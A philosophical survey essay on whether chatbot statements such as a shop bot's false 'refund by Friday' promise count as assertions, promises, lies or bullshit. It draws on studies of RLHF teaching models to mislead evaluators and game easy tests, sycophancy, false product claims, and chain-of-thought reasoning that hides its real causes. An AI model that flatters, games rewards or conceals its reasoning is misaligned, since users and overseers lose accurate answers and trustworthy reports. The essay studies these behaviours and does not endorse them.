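On this argument, a system can act only if there is a difference between its malfunctioning and its doing the wrong thing on purpose. A clerk who wrongly tells a customer "Friday" may have misread a screen, or may have lied to get rid of her. It is hard to say what lying would be for the bot, unless the shop had told it to give early dates. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to reach the related conclusion that a chatbot adapts to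 what users write but does not reflect on the norms it follows and change its conduct accordingly.

It is less clear that a goal must originate in whoever pursues it. Natural selection gave organisms their drive to survive, and a call-centre worker makes promises in pursuit of targets that a manager set. Perhaps the worker differs from a model in being able to refuse. If so, somebody would have to investigate whether a model can depart from its given goals for a reason, which can't be settled by pointing out that people built the model.

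### Descriptive function and sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion that do not mention intentions. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

A descriptive function is the function of being true or informative. Williams and Bayne explain that the outputs of a model that has only learned to predict the next token might function merely to be statistically probable. If developers then fine-tune the model for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, having support in a source), its outputs may acquire the function of being true. This is a selected function, so it depends on the model's training, not on the wording of any one output.

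Sanction matters to Butlin and Viebahn because they regard assertion as a social practice with rules. People trust a speaker less when she says false things, which gives her a reason to be careful. This sanction works only if hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their tracking it, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users notice which chatbots are unreliable, and human ratings during training shape a model's behaviour. But Butlin and Viebahn think that current systems have no interests, so nothing is good or bad for them.

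They defend the point about interests with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its reliability and it responds, but nobody would say that it asserts anything or that its users have punished it. On this view, it probably falls short because it lacks consciousness, or at least any concern for itself or its surroundings.

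If the shop trained its bot only to keep customers happy, the sentence about the refund lacks a descriptive function and is not an assertion. If the shop trained the bot for accuracy, the sentence may have that function, but it still isn't an assertion because the bot cannot be penalized. Retraining it or switching it off after the complaint would not be a penalty.

Some cases cast doubt on the idea that a speaker must have something to lose in order to assert. A woman who confesses to a crime an hour before her death asserts that she did it, although her credibility will soon be of no use to her. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that she is still the kind of being that others can sanction. Companies are a harder case. A shop appears to assert things in its annual report, and it is harmed if investors stop believing it, but a shop is not conscious. The natural reply is that its owners and staff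 have interests. But if their interests are enough for the shop, the interests of the people behind the bot may be relevant too.

### Speaking on the company's behalf

In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel proposed that responsibility for machine speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to a shop for flour. When she asks for it, she is making her father's request. Philosophers call her the proxy and him the principal.

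Green and Michel develop this into a theory. A tax official who writes to tell you that you owe the State of Missouri $198 speaks for the state. She must have the state's authority and keep to what the state is already committed to, but she doesn't need elaborate intentions about your state of mind. Green and Michel then describe two machines. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and posts fines automatically. They think it conveys information without asserting anything, because it has no mental representations. RobotCop is an imaginary police robot that questions drivers, considers their explanations, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to €20. They argue that it performs speech acts on behalf of the police because it has beliefs and objectives, though not necessarily consciousness. They claim only that such machines are technologically possible, not that anyone has built one.

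One premise of Green and Michel's argument is that some machines, such as Traffic I, convey information as proxies and stay within their principal's commitments. The other is that any machine that does so performs speech acts. Together these imply that Traffic I performs speech acts, which Green and Michel deny. To avoid this contradiction, they need to add to the second premise the condition that the machine has objectives. The argument would then apply to a language model only if someone could show that the model has objectives.

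The refund sentence also exposes a gap in the account. If the shop's policy were to pay within three days, the bot would be carrying out a commitment the shop already had. But the policy allows ten working days, so "by Friday" goes beyond it. Green and Michel offer sufficient but not necessary conditions for a speech act, so their account doesn't settle whether the refund sentence is one, though this is the case where the customer most needs an answer. The section on readers and courts describes similar disputes that courts have had to decide.

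Bender (2024) contrasts older flight-booking systems with conversational programs like ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s. A booking system prompts the user for a date or a destination because its database needs one, so there is a definite intent behind each message. The only intent behind a conversational program's text might be to make it engaging and on topic, which Bender considers too remote from what the text means. By the same reasoning, if the shop's bot could only copy a date from the payment system into a fixed sentence, that sentence would clearly be the shop's, whereas a freely generated one has a much looser connection to anything that anyone at the shop had in mind.

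Williams and Bayne take a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn. When a proxy merely reads out a script, the principal makes the assertion. Proxies who are free to choose their words, such as press officers, make their own assertions about what the principal thinks. Chatbots resemble the press officer more than the script reader, but a press officer needs all the abilities whose presence in chatbots is disputed.

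### When nobody answers for what the machine wrote

Löhr accepts that we deal with a company when we use a simple voice assistant to shop. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But he thinks the proxy model fails for more sophisticated chatbots and leaves what he calls a speech act responsibility gap, where we look for somebody to hold to a statement or promise and find nobody suitable.

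Löhr's main example is a hypothetical "Alexa 2.0", sold with a warning in the manual that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians examine the device, find no defect, and explain that it is still learning. On another occasion, Alexa "promises" to buy a new product when it comes out, and doesn't. Amazon cannot say why, and Amazon itself never promised to buy the product. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they aren't speaking at all and that we have no words for what they do.

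The example depends largely on the manual, which tells the buyer to expect mistakes. The shop's customer never agreed to expect them. The shop also chose to let a bot write freely about refunds, when it could have connected the bot to the payment system or limited it to fixed sentences. These differences make her case closer to the chocolate than to the oven.

Löhr's gap is easier to see if the customer complains on Saturday and the bot replies, "I'm sorry. I promise to be more careful about dates in future." The shop can pay the refund and compensate her. But no one at the shop has committed to being more careful about dates, and the bot may keep no record of the conversation, so if the sentence is a promise, it is hard to say who made it.

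### Who "I" might refer to

On the proxy view, the speaker is the shop. Another candidate is the network itself, but one network may be producing the refund sentence, a pirate's threats and a student's essay in separate conversations at the same time. If it asserted all of its output, it would constantly contradict itself.

In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas suggested that language models are better understood as models of agents. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a system that predicts the writing of many people does better if it infers what sort of person wrote the text so far. After a careful paragraph by a doctor, the likely continuation is what a careful doctor would write. On this account, the network has no single set of beliefs and goals, but it can approximate those of a particular writer while it continues that writer's text. A model that produces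 "I promise your refund will arrive by Friday" would be predicting what a helpful shop assistant would write.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2023, describing a chatbot as playing a character. This lets us say that the *character* believes or wants something without saying so of the system. In their example, a person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer without having chosen one. If somebody has it generate the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with the answers so far. There may likewise be no settled expectation behind "Friday". If the bot writes "Tuesday" or "within two weeks" on other attempts, it makes little sense to ask what it really thought.

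Treating the character as the speaker explains the "I" rather well, but it doesn't help the customer, because a character's promises bind only within the story, as Hamlet's do within the play.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but argues that users treat them as props in a game of make-believe, as an actor might use a banana for Brutus's dagger. The banana can serve as a dagger whatever the farmer intended. Mallory applies this to a well-known story about the chatbot ELIZA. Its creator's secretary had watched him write the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He thought this showed delusion. Mallory thinks she was imagining a therapist, much as people imagine things at the theatre, without believing there was one.

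Make-believe can also convey real information. When someone says a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot, you pretend Italy is a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory thinks people learn from chatbots in the same way, treating them rather like scientific instruments. Mallory's account resembles Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz meaning, but it also explains how readers can gain knowledge from text that asserts nothing.

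The theory covers only part of what happens to our customer. If she thinks she is chatting with an employee, she isn't making believe. If she knows it is a bot, and the bot is usually right, she may reasonably conclude that the money will come on Friday. But if the promise occurs only in make-believe, no one has a duty to keep it.

Finally, the user can be the speaker. Suppose the customer asks a chatbot to draft a message to her landlord, reads "I promise to pay by Friday", and presses send. She has promised, just as she would have if a friend had drafted it. This is the easiest case because she read the sentence and adopted it. If she lets a program answer her messages without looking at them, the case is harder because she is in much the same position as the shop.

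### Assertion as a matter of degree

Williams and Bayne reject both the proxy view and fictionalism. They object to Mallory's claim that chatbots differ from calculators only in how well they serve as props, because chatbots do much more of what asserters do. A chatbot can explain a statement, defend it, and withdraw it when challenged. It can also produce questions, warnings and fiction, and we don't complain that a made-up story is false.

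Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers. A small child who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She has some grasp of the word, limited insight into other minds, and no reputation to protect, so it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and suggest that chatbots also proto-assert, but with a different mix of strengths. A chatbot may understand many words better than a toddler, and it may have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs (see the section on probes).

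Green and Michel had objected to Nickel that promising and asserting don't come in degrees. Williams and Bayne reply that the abilities behind them clearly do, since children acquire them gradually. Both can be true. People can swim more or less well, but a lifeguard still has to decide whether to let someone into the deep end. Calling the refund sentence a proto-promise describes the bot well, but it leaves open whether the shop owes the customer anything on Friday, and so what she may expect. That question rarely matters with toddlers, because adults don't plan their finances around what toddlers say.

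### Keeping score

In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens begins with an email that contains a promise, an order or a job offer. Until recently, the recipient could assume that a human had written it. If only humans can perform speech acts, the recipient now has to find out whether a human wrote each such email before treating it as a promise, order or offer. Cousens thinks that we would then lose the ability to make promises online, and that it would be better to revise the theory of speech acts.

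Cousens proposes that an utterance is a promise because of its effect on the "conversational score", the philosopher David Lewis's term for a running record of who has said what and what everyone may now take for granted. He contrasts this with two more familiar views, on which an utterance is a promise because of what the speaker intended or because of the audience's "uptake". He points out that uptake usually means recognising the speaker's intention, so the second view still relies on the speaker having one.

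After the bot's sentence, the score of the conversation includes a refund by Friday. The customer can write "You promised it by Friday", and a reply that ignored this would be improper. On Cousens's view, that may be enough for a promise. The approach is practical because anyone with the transcript can reconstruct the score, and it fits well with the idea of conventional function.

But something has to determine which utterances change the score. The sleeper's "I promise to visit you" presumably doesn't, and the obvious explanation is that he didn't mean it. Cousens could say instead that a sleeping person isn't taking part in the conversation, whereas the bot is. He accepts that his approach may allow people to make promises unintentionally, and thinks it is worthwhile anyway. The score must also show *whose* commitment the refund is. If it is the bot's, Löhr's problem returns, and if it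 is the shop's, we need to explain how a bot can commit a shop to something. Bender, who asks whether computers can have public commitments at all, explains the term by saying that people are on record as having said certain things. But a transcript can record the bot's sentence without settling who is answerable for it.

### Lying without an intent to deceive

Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive someone. The refund sentence is false if the money doesn't arrive, but it is probably not a lie by this definition, because even if models have beliefs, a bot with no access to the payment system is unlikely to have one about this refund.

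Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intent to deceive, because of cases like this one. A student has cheated, the dean has proof, and each knows that the other knows this. The student still says "I didn't cheat", perhaps because the dean only punishes people who confess. She seems to be lying, even though she can't hope to fool anyone.

Green and Michel define a lie as an assertion that the speaker does not believe. If a machine can assert things but has no beliefs, this definition makes everything it asserts a lie, including "Paris is the capital of France". We can avoid this by requiring the speaker to believe that the statement is *false*. We then need evidence about what the machine represents as true, which some researchers look for with probes.

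A machine can also deceive people because its makers intended it to. Green and Michel imagine RobotCops that sometimes tell a protesting driver, "My radar registered that you were traveling 10 km/h over the speed limit", whether or not it's true. They took the idea from Volkswagen, whose cars masked their emissions when they detected a test. Green and Michel describe the robots as lying, though they don't claim that the cars did. In both cases, the people who designed the machine intended to mislead. If the shop had told its bot to name early dates so that customers would stop complaining, the shop would be deceiving its customers, and we could say so without deciding whether the bot can lie.

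### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk that shows no concern for the truth, unlike lying, which requires the speaker to keep track of what is true in order to hide it. The term seems to fit a bot that writes "by Friday" without any information about the refund.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a similar claim about models trained on human ratings. Its example is a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The paper describes this as an assertion that presents the speaker as being in a position to know, and argues that the reward encourages politeness to users and indifference to truth. The paper assumes that the output is an assertion, which Butlin and Viebahn deny, but its point about indifference can hold without that assumption.

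Frankfurt's own definition also involves intent, because his bullshitter tries to conceal that he doesn't care about the truth. In a 2024 article about ChatGPT, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguished "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker means to mislead people about what he is up to, from "soft" bullshit, in which he is merely indifferent to the truth. Soft bullshit requires no intent to mislead, so a machine could more plausibly produce it.

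Indifference to the truth has to mean more than lacking an attitude toward it, since even a kettle lacks one. One way to make this precise is to ask whether the truth of a model's statements affected which ones its training reinforced. The answer will vary between models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that training for correctness can give outputs a descriptive function. *The Polite Liar* has a stronger case where the reward depends on whether people like a response, especially if they cannot check it.

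Two shops' bots could write the same sentence, saying that a refund will arrive by Friday. One shop trained its bot on the ratings customers give at the end of a chat. Customers like an early date, and they rate the chat before any money is due, so the rating is the same whether or not the refund arrives. The other shop checked each date against its payment records and penalised the bot for wrong ones. "By Friday" is soft bullshit from the first bot and at least an attempt at accuracy from the second, but a customer who has only the transcript can't tell which bot wrote it.

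## Evidence from training: what the text was rewarded for doing

The customer waiting for her refund couldn't tell from the transcript which shop's bot had written "by Friday", but someone with the training records could. Training history is evidence about selected function, meaning the effect for which something was selected. Philosophers developed the idea of selected function mainly for living things.

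### How selection gives something a function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference: animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. For Ruth Millikan, whose theory of words Grindrod uses, a thing's function is to do whatever its ancestors did that explains why copies of them exist. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can say that something is wrong with it.

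Learning can give a behavior a function, as evolution can. A dog may offer its paw to strangers because its owner used to give it a biscuit for doing so, and the function of the habit is to get biscuits. Philosophers call such functions "etiological" because they depend on causal history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a short paper that argues against using them for AI, describes how other philosophers have applied them to machine learning. Those philosophers hold that training can select a model's internal states because they carry information, much as evolution may have preserved a pattern of activity in frogs' brains because it carried information about flies.

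One can reason about a model's outputs in the same way, by asking which outputs training made more common, what signal did so, and which effect of the outputs produced that signal. At the shop that trained its bot on customer ratings, training made early dates more common because they pleased customers, who then gave higher ratings. The function of naming an early date is therefore to please the customer, not to tell her when the money will come, even if the date sometimes turns out to be right.

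The effect is usually the hardest part to establish. Because a whole response shares one reward, a phrase can spread without contributing to that reward, just as the heart's thumping spread along with its pumping. Some habits may have no selected function, such as the unexpected Russian replies that researchers traced to bad training data (see the section on natural language autoencoders).

### The same words under different training signals

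Suppose a model hedges, apologises or writes "Wait". The table gives a likely function for each under three kinds of training.

| Output | Predicting human text | Reward for human approval | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This may be wrong" | to appear where people would hedge | to make the answer seem careful | probably none, since a hedge doesn't make an answer right |
| "I'm sorry, you're right" | to appear where people would apologise | to placate the user | probably none, unless it leads to a correction |
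| "Wait" | to appear where people would reconsider | to make the answer look thorough | to bring about a recheck that catches mistakes |

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next word. People apologise to repair relationships, which helps explain where apologies occur in the training text, but the model's score does not depend on whether an apology repaired anything. Grindrod's argument implies that the word "sorry" can keep the function that generations of speakers gave it. The model's tendency to produce the word, however, has the function of fitting the training text. Butlin and Viebahn therefore deny that a model with only this training produces outputs with a descriptive function.

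Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates finished responses, uses the same kind of signal, but developers choose the responses. If they choose polite ones, the model will apologise more, and the developers' reasons for choosing them become part of the explanation for the apologies.

Many models go through all of these kinds of training, so a habit can begin for one reason and continue for another. Similarly, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before birds used them to fly.

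### What a reward for approval selects

Developers often use human approval as a stand-in for something else they want, such as correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when approval and correctness differ. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on approval. The models in the study were small and are now dated. In the reading task, a model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The reward came from a second model that predicted human judgements. One version of the second model had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and another from people's preferences between chatbot responses in general.

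Wen and colleagues then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, without telling them whether the response came from before or after training. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it raised the evaluators' approval of its answers by 6.0 percentage points with the reward based on arguments and 9.4 with the general one. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward based on arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. With the reward based on arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Their feedback suggested that the model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence.

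In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than using human judgements directly. They chose this reward because they had noticed that people checking a program usually wrote two or three simple tests. It agreed with human judgements better than real correctness did (the correlations were 0.59 and 0.49). Evaluators could run the programs and had ten minutes for each, but their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after training. Training had selected programs for passing easy tests, not for being correct, so a reader told that a model learned from "verifiable" rewards still needs to know what the tests checked.

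Training selected the model's arguments for winning approval. An argument that wins approval for a wrong answer misleads people, but this doesn't show that the function of the model's arguments was to mislead, because correct arguments that convinced people would have earned the reward too.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case much like the refund. A shopping assistant has information about the features of some products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't cover it. Before training for user satisfaction, the model Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed otherwise, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After training,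 the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the training had damaged the model's knowledge of the facts by comparing its claims with the probabilities it gave to the same statements in multiple-choice questions. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probabilities and the claims. Suppose an assistant gives half the phones in a shop a 90% chance of supporting 5G and the other half a 10% chance. If it says "yes" for exactly the likely phones, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says "yes" for exactly the unlikely ones, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because its answers still depend on the probabilities, just as a consistent liar's answers depend on the truth. If it says "yes" equally often for both groups, r is 0 and the index is 1.

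Training raised the index by 0.285, which means the model's claims became less closely tied to its own estimates. This looks more like soft bullshit than confusion, provided a multiple-choice probability is a fair measure of what the model takes to be true.

The results for hedges are harder to interpret. After training, the shopping assistant used more "weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases". These words were associated with slightly worse purchases before training, but showed no clear association afterwards. Meanwhile, the estimated harm to customers from true but misleading statements nearly doubled. Training may have increased the hedges because they helped to satisfy people, or because they accompanied something else that did. People barely agreed about which responses contained weasel words and the other kinds of bullshit, so the counts are rough.

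### Where agreement with users comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that people prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues that found such a preference in Anthropic's training data. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after training on preferences.

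Measurements at each stage of training complicate this explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three sycophancy tests to three small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

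The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, which agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No automatic test can verify a political opinion, so if the rewards were in fact verifiable, the model can't have earned them by agreeing with users' politics. The increase may be a side effect of something else that the stage changed. In another model, Tülu 3, the same kind of stage raised agreement by only 1.5 points.

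In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five families. In some runs, the prompt contained a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". In others, the user objected after the model had answered.

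Whether a user's claim changes a model's answer depends partly on how strongly the model favored that answer beforehand. Suppose a model rates C, the right answer, twenty times as probable as B, and a user's claim multiplies B's probability relative to C by seven. C is still almost three times as probable, so the model still answers C. If C had started only four times as probable, the same claim would have changed the answer to B. The training that follows pretraining made models favor their answers much more strongly, so a claim in the prompt changed those answers less often, even when it shifted the relative probabilities just as much.

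Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong, so training on approval can't have produced this tendency. A model could learn it by predicting text, since an answer that a writer credits to a professor is more likely to be the answer given later in the text.

Conversations gave a different result. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In Tülu 3, the tendency to drop correct answers was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

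Yang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They found that Llama 3.1, the pretrained model behind Tülu 3, gave up correct answers under pressure 59% of the time. But their challenges could suggest another answer and support it with reasons and citations. The same pretrained model gave in about half the time when the user in Yao and colleagues' experiment suggested another answer. A bare objection better tests whether a model gives way to disagreement alone.

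Neither study counted apologies, but both bear on how to read "I'm sorry, you're right". If a model learned to give way from example responses, it didn't learn to do so by winning approval. Winning approval could still be the habit's function, because function on this account depends on why a habit persists. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy from the models' internal activity and found that preferred responses scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three sets of preference data. Preference training may therefore have preserved a habit that it didn't create. To test this, researchers could repeat that stage with preferences that are neutral about agreement and see whether the habit weakens.

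People's approval may also have influenced the text at an earlier stage. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example responses. If a large model learned to apologise because people liked apologies, and a small model copied the apology, then people's approval partly explains why the small model apologises, even if nobody rated its own apologies.

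### Why words tend to keep their ordinary meaning

If rewards can change the function of a model's sentences, they might also change what its words convey. For example, if "wait" came to mark only a change of method, readers who took it in its ordinary sense would misunderstand the chain of thought.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain why they expect current models to use words much as people do. The paper estimates how long a sequence of computations a model can carry out without writing down an intermediate step that people can read, so it matters whether people can understand the steps. A model that learns to predict human text does best if it treats words as having the meanings people give them. They call this the "natural language prior". In their view, further training preserves it if the model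 learns to imitate human writing or to produce text that looks good to people.

Rewarding correct answers also favors chains of thought that help the model reach the answer, whether or not people can follow them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that pretraining still has more influence on current models, but that a large increase in this kind of reinforcement learning could change that. The risk of unreadable reasoning is greater in experimental designs where the intermediate steps are lists of numbers instead of words. If training selects those lists only for solving problems, nothing keeps them close to human language.

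Researchers can test a chain of thought by replacing it with a paraphrase. If the model was using only the ordinary meaning of the words, its performance shouldn't fall, although unfamiliar wording can disrupt it for unrelated reasons. The next section describes such experiments.

Training on human approval can help words keep their usual meanings, even though Wen and colleagues found that it made wrong answers more convincing. An argument built on invented evidence persuades readers only if its words have their usual meanings. The natural language prior gives us a reason to think that "Wait, let me check that again" still expresses the idea of checking, but not that a check follows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this argument to the content of the intermediate steps, and say that it doesn't reveal the computation that produced them.

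### Missing records and competing descriptions

People outside an AI company can rarely reconstruct a model's training history. Yang and colleagues had to use small models with published training recipes, and even then the text used to pretrain Llama 3.1 was unavailable. They also couldn't trace the training data of the larger models that wrote many of the examples. A customer who wants to know why a bot wrote "by Friday" will usually have even less information.

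Even complete records would leave some questions open, because a single reward can fit several descriptions of a function. Philosophers have long argued over whether the activity in the frog's brain has the function of detecting flies, food, or small dark moving things. These mostly went together where frogs evolved. Similarly, the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment could have the function of passing easy tests or of satisfying a person who checks quickly. The first, narrower description is closer to what earned the reward, but it is less useful for predicting how the model will behave when there are no tests.

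Cases where the descriptions imply different answers are helpful. The shopping experiment created such a case by making the pleasing answer false. However, this kind of experiment shows what the model does after training, possibly in a situation that never arose during training. If the pleasing answer and the true one had always been the same in training, we could not tell from the training history alone which of them the reward had selected.

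### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes to define functions without appealing to history. On its view, a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, which the paper calls a "deployment function". Anything a part of the system does that contributes to this counts as a function of that part, even if nobody knows the part exists. Roman concrete, for example, resists seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so forming them was one of the minerals' functions. The paper is about what a model's internal states represent, but the idea extends easily to the model's outputs.

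Training rewarded the shopping assistant for claims that pleased customers, so on the historical account a false claim that pleases a customer is performing its function. Judged by its deployment function, the same claim is a malfunction if the shop deployed the assistant to inform customers, and most customers would agree. The paper argues that deployment functions also suit researchers better, who usually want to know whether a model does the job people now use it for.

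This reintroduces intention, though not necessarily a communicative intention. A shop can intend its bot to answer questions about refunds without anyone intending a particular customer to believe that her refund will arrive by Friday. It is harder to decide whose intentions count. If the shop deployed its assistant to sell phones and the customer uses it to learn about them, a false claim about 5G may help the shop make a sale while leaving the customer misinformed.

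Which account to use should depend on what one wants to know. Explaining why a model keeps apologising, or predicting whether it will apologise to the next user, requires finding out what training reinforced. Deciding whether the apology is a fault also requires asking what people wanted the model to do.

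## Experiments that change the prompt or replace the text

Researchers without a model's training records can still experiment on it by changing the prompt, or the text the model has written so far, and comparing the answers. They don't have to look at the model's internal states. Most of the results concern the causal role of the written reasoning or of something in the prompt.

### Adding a hint to the prompt

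In the hint test, researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a cue that favors a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They keep the cases in which the model switches to A and check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. If the cue changes 40 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%.

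Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, using worked examples in the prompt to bias the model towards a particular option. For instance, the right option in every example might be A. According to Lanham, Chen and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), the model's answer followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave a different explanation and didn't mention the examples. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* takes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

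Despite this result, the reasoning may have affected the answer. The bias may have led the model to write an argument for A, which may then have led it to answer A. The next section describes experiments that test this by moving the reasoning into a prompt without the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hint tests to models trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Later papers summarise the results a little differently. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports disclosure rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, describe the rates as often below 20% in the settings tested but much higher in others.

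Newer tests have found more disclosure, though the figures depend on the judging method. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models and 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. With the language model Sonnet as the judge, the average disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%. Judging with a two-stage pipeline instead gave an average of 82.6% and reversed the order of some models. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored well below the larger OLMo-3.1-32B-Think with Sonnet as the judge (56.9% against 81.0%) but above it with the pipeline (80.2% against 71.9%).

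The test also assumes that the hint caused the switch, which isn't always true. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult multiple-choice questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A model that reaches the hinted answer by luck didn't use the hint, so counting these cases as failures to disclose it makes the model look less open than it is.

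### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

Suppose the professor's remark did cause the switch. The model might write, "Option A fits the dates best, so the answer is A," or, "I ignored the professor and went only by the dates." Both explanations fail the hint test, but only the second contains a false statement about where the answer came from.

Everything in the first explanation could be true. The remark may have led the model to examine A more closely, and the dates may then have helped it decide. People often give incomplete explanations like this. A diner who orders the leek soup because the waiter recommended it may tell her friend only that she likes leeks, which is true and was probably part of the reason.

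A reader can still use an incomplete explanation as evidence of some causes, as long as she doesn't assume it lists them all. A false explanation misleads her about the process. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests alone can't support strong conclusions about unfaithfulness. Treating every unmentioned hint as a failure assumes that the model's computation could be written out as a tidy sequence of steps.

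An omission is harder to excuse when somebody has asked for the cause. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The models produced the expected item more than 99% of the time without the insertion, and much less often with it. When asked to explain their answers, most models rarely disclosed the inserted thought, especially if it was extreme. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions fairly often but extreme ones only 17.9% of the time. The disclosure rate doesn't separate false explanations from incomplete ones, so somebody would have to read the explanations to tell which they were.

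METR separates the two questions with two standards. Strict faithfulness requires a model to acknowledge that it used the clue, while relaxed faithfulness only requires it to show every major step in working the clue out. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. This fails the strict standard because the story about the dream is false, but it passes the relaxed one because a reader can follow the whole calculation.

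### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

A model can process "the professor says A" without writing anything down, so its chain of thought doesn't need to mention the professor. METR tested what happens when a clue takes work to understand. One of its clues gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin filler text, for a total of 4,056.

The researchers first gave the model each clue on its own and asked for an immediate answer. If the model answered correctly no more than 1% of the time, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought. They then attached clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely.

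The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the clue required a chain of thought and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. They also gave the chains of thought to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clues. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well at detecting the use of the easiest clues, even though the models often didn't acknowledge using them.

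These results are strong, but the task was rather artificial. METR had to push the models to use the clues, which they usually ignored, and the runs with and without clues came from different kinds of prompts, which may have made o3's job easier. Still, the results support METR's suggestion that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a narrative. If a model can't finish a calculation without writing something down, what it writes must contain the information in some form, though people may not be able to read it.

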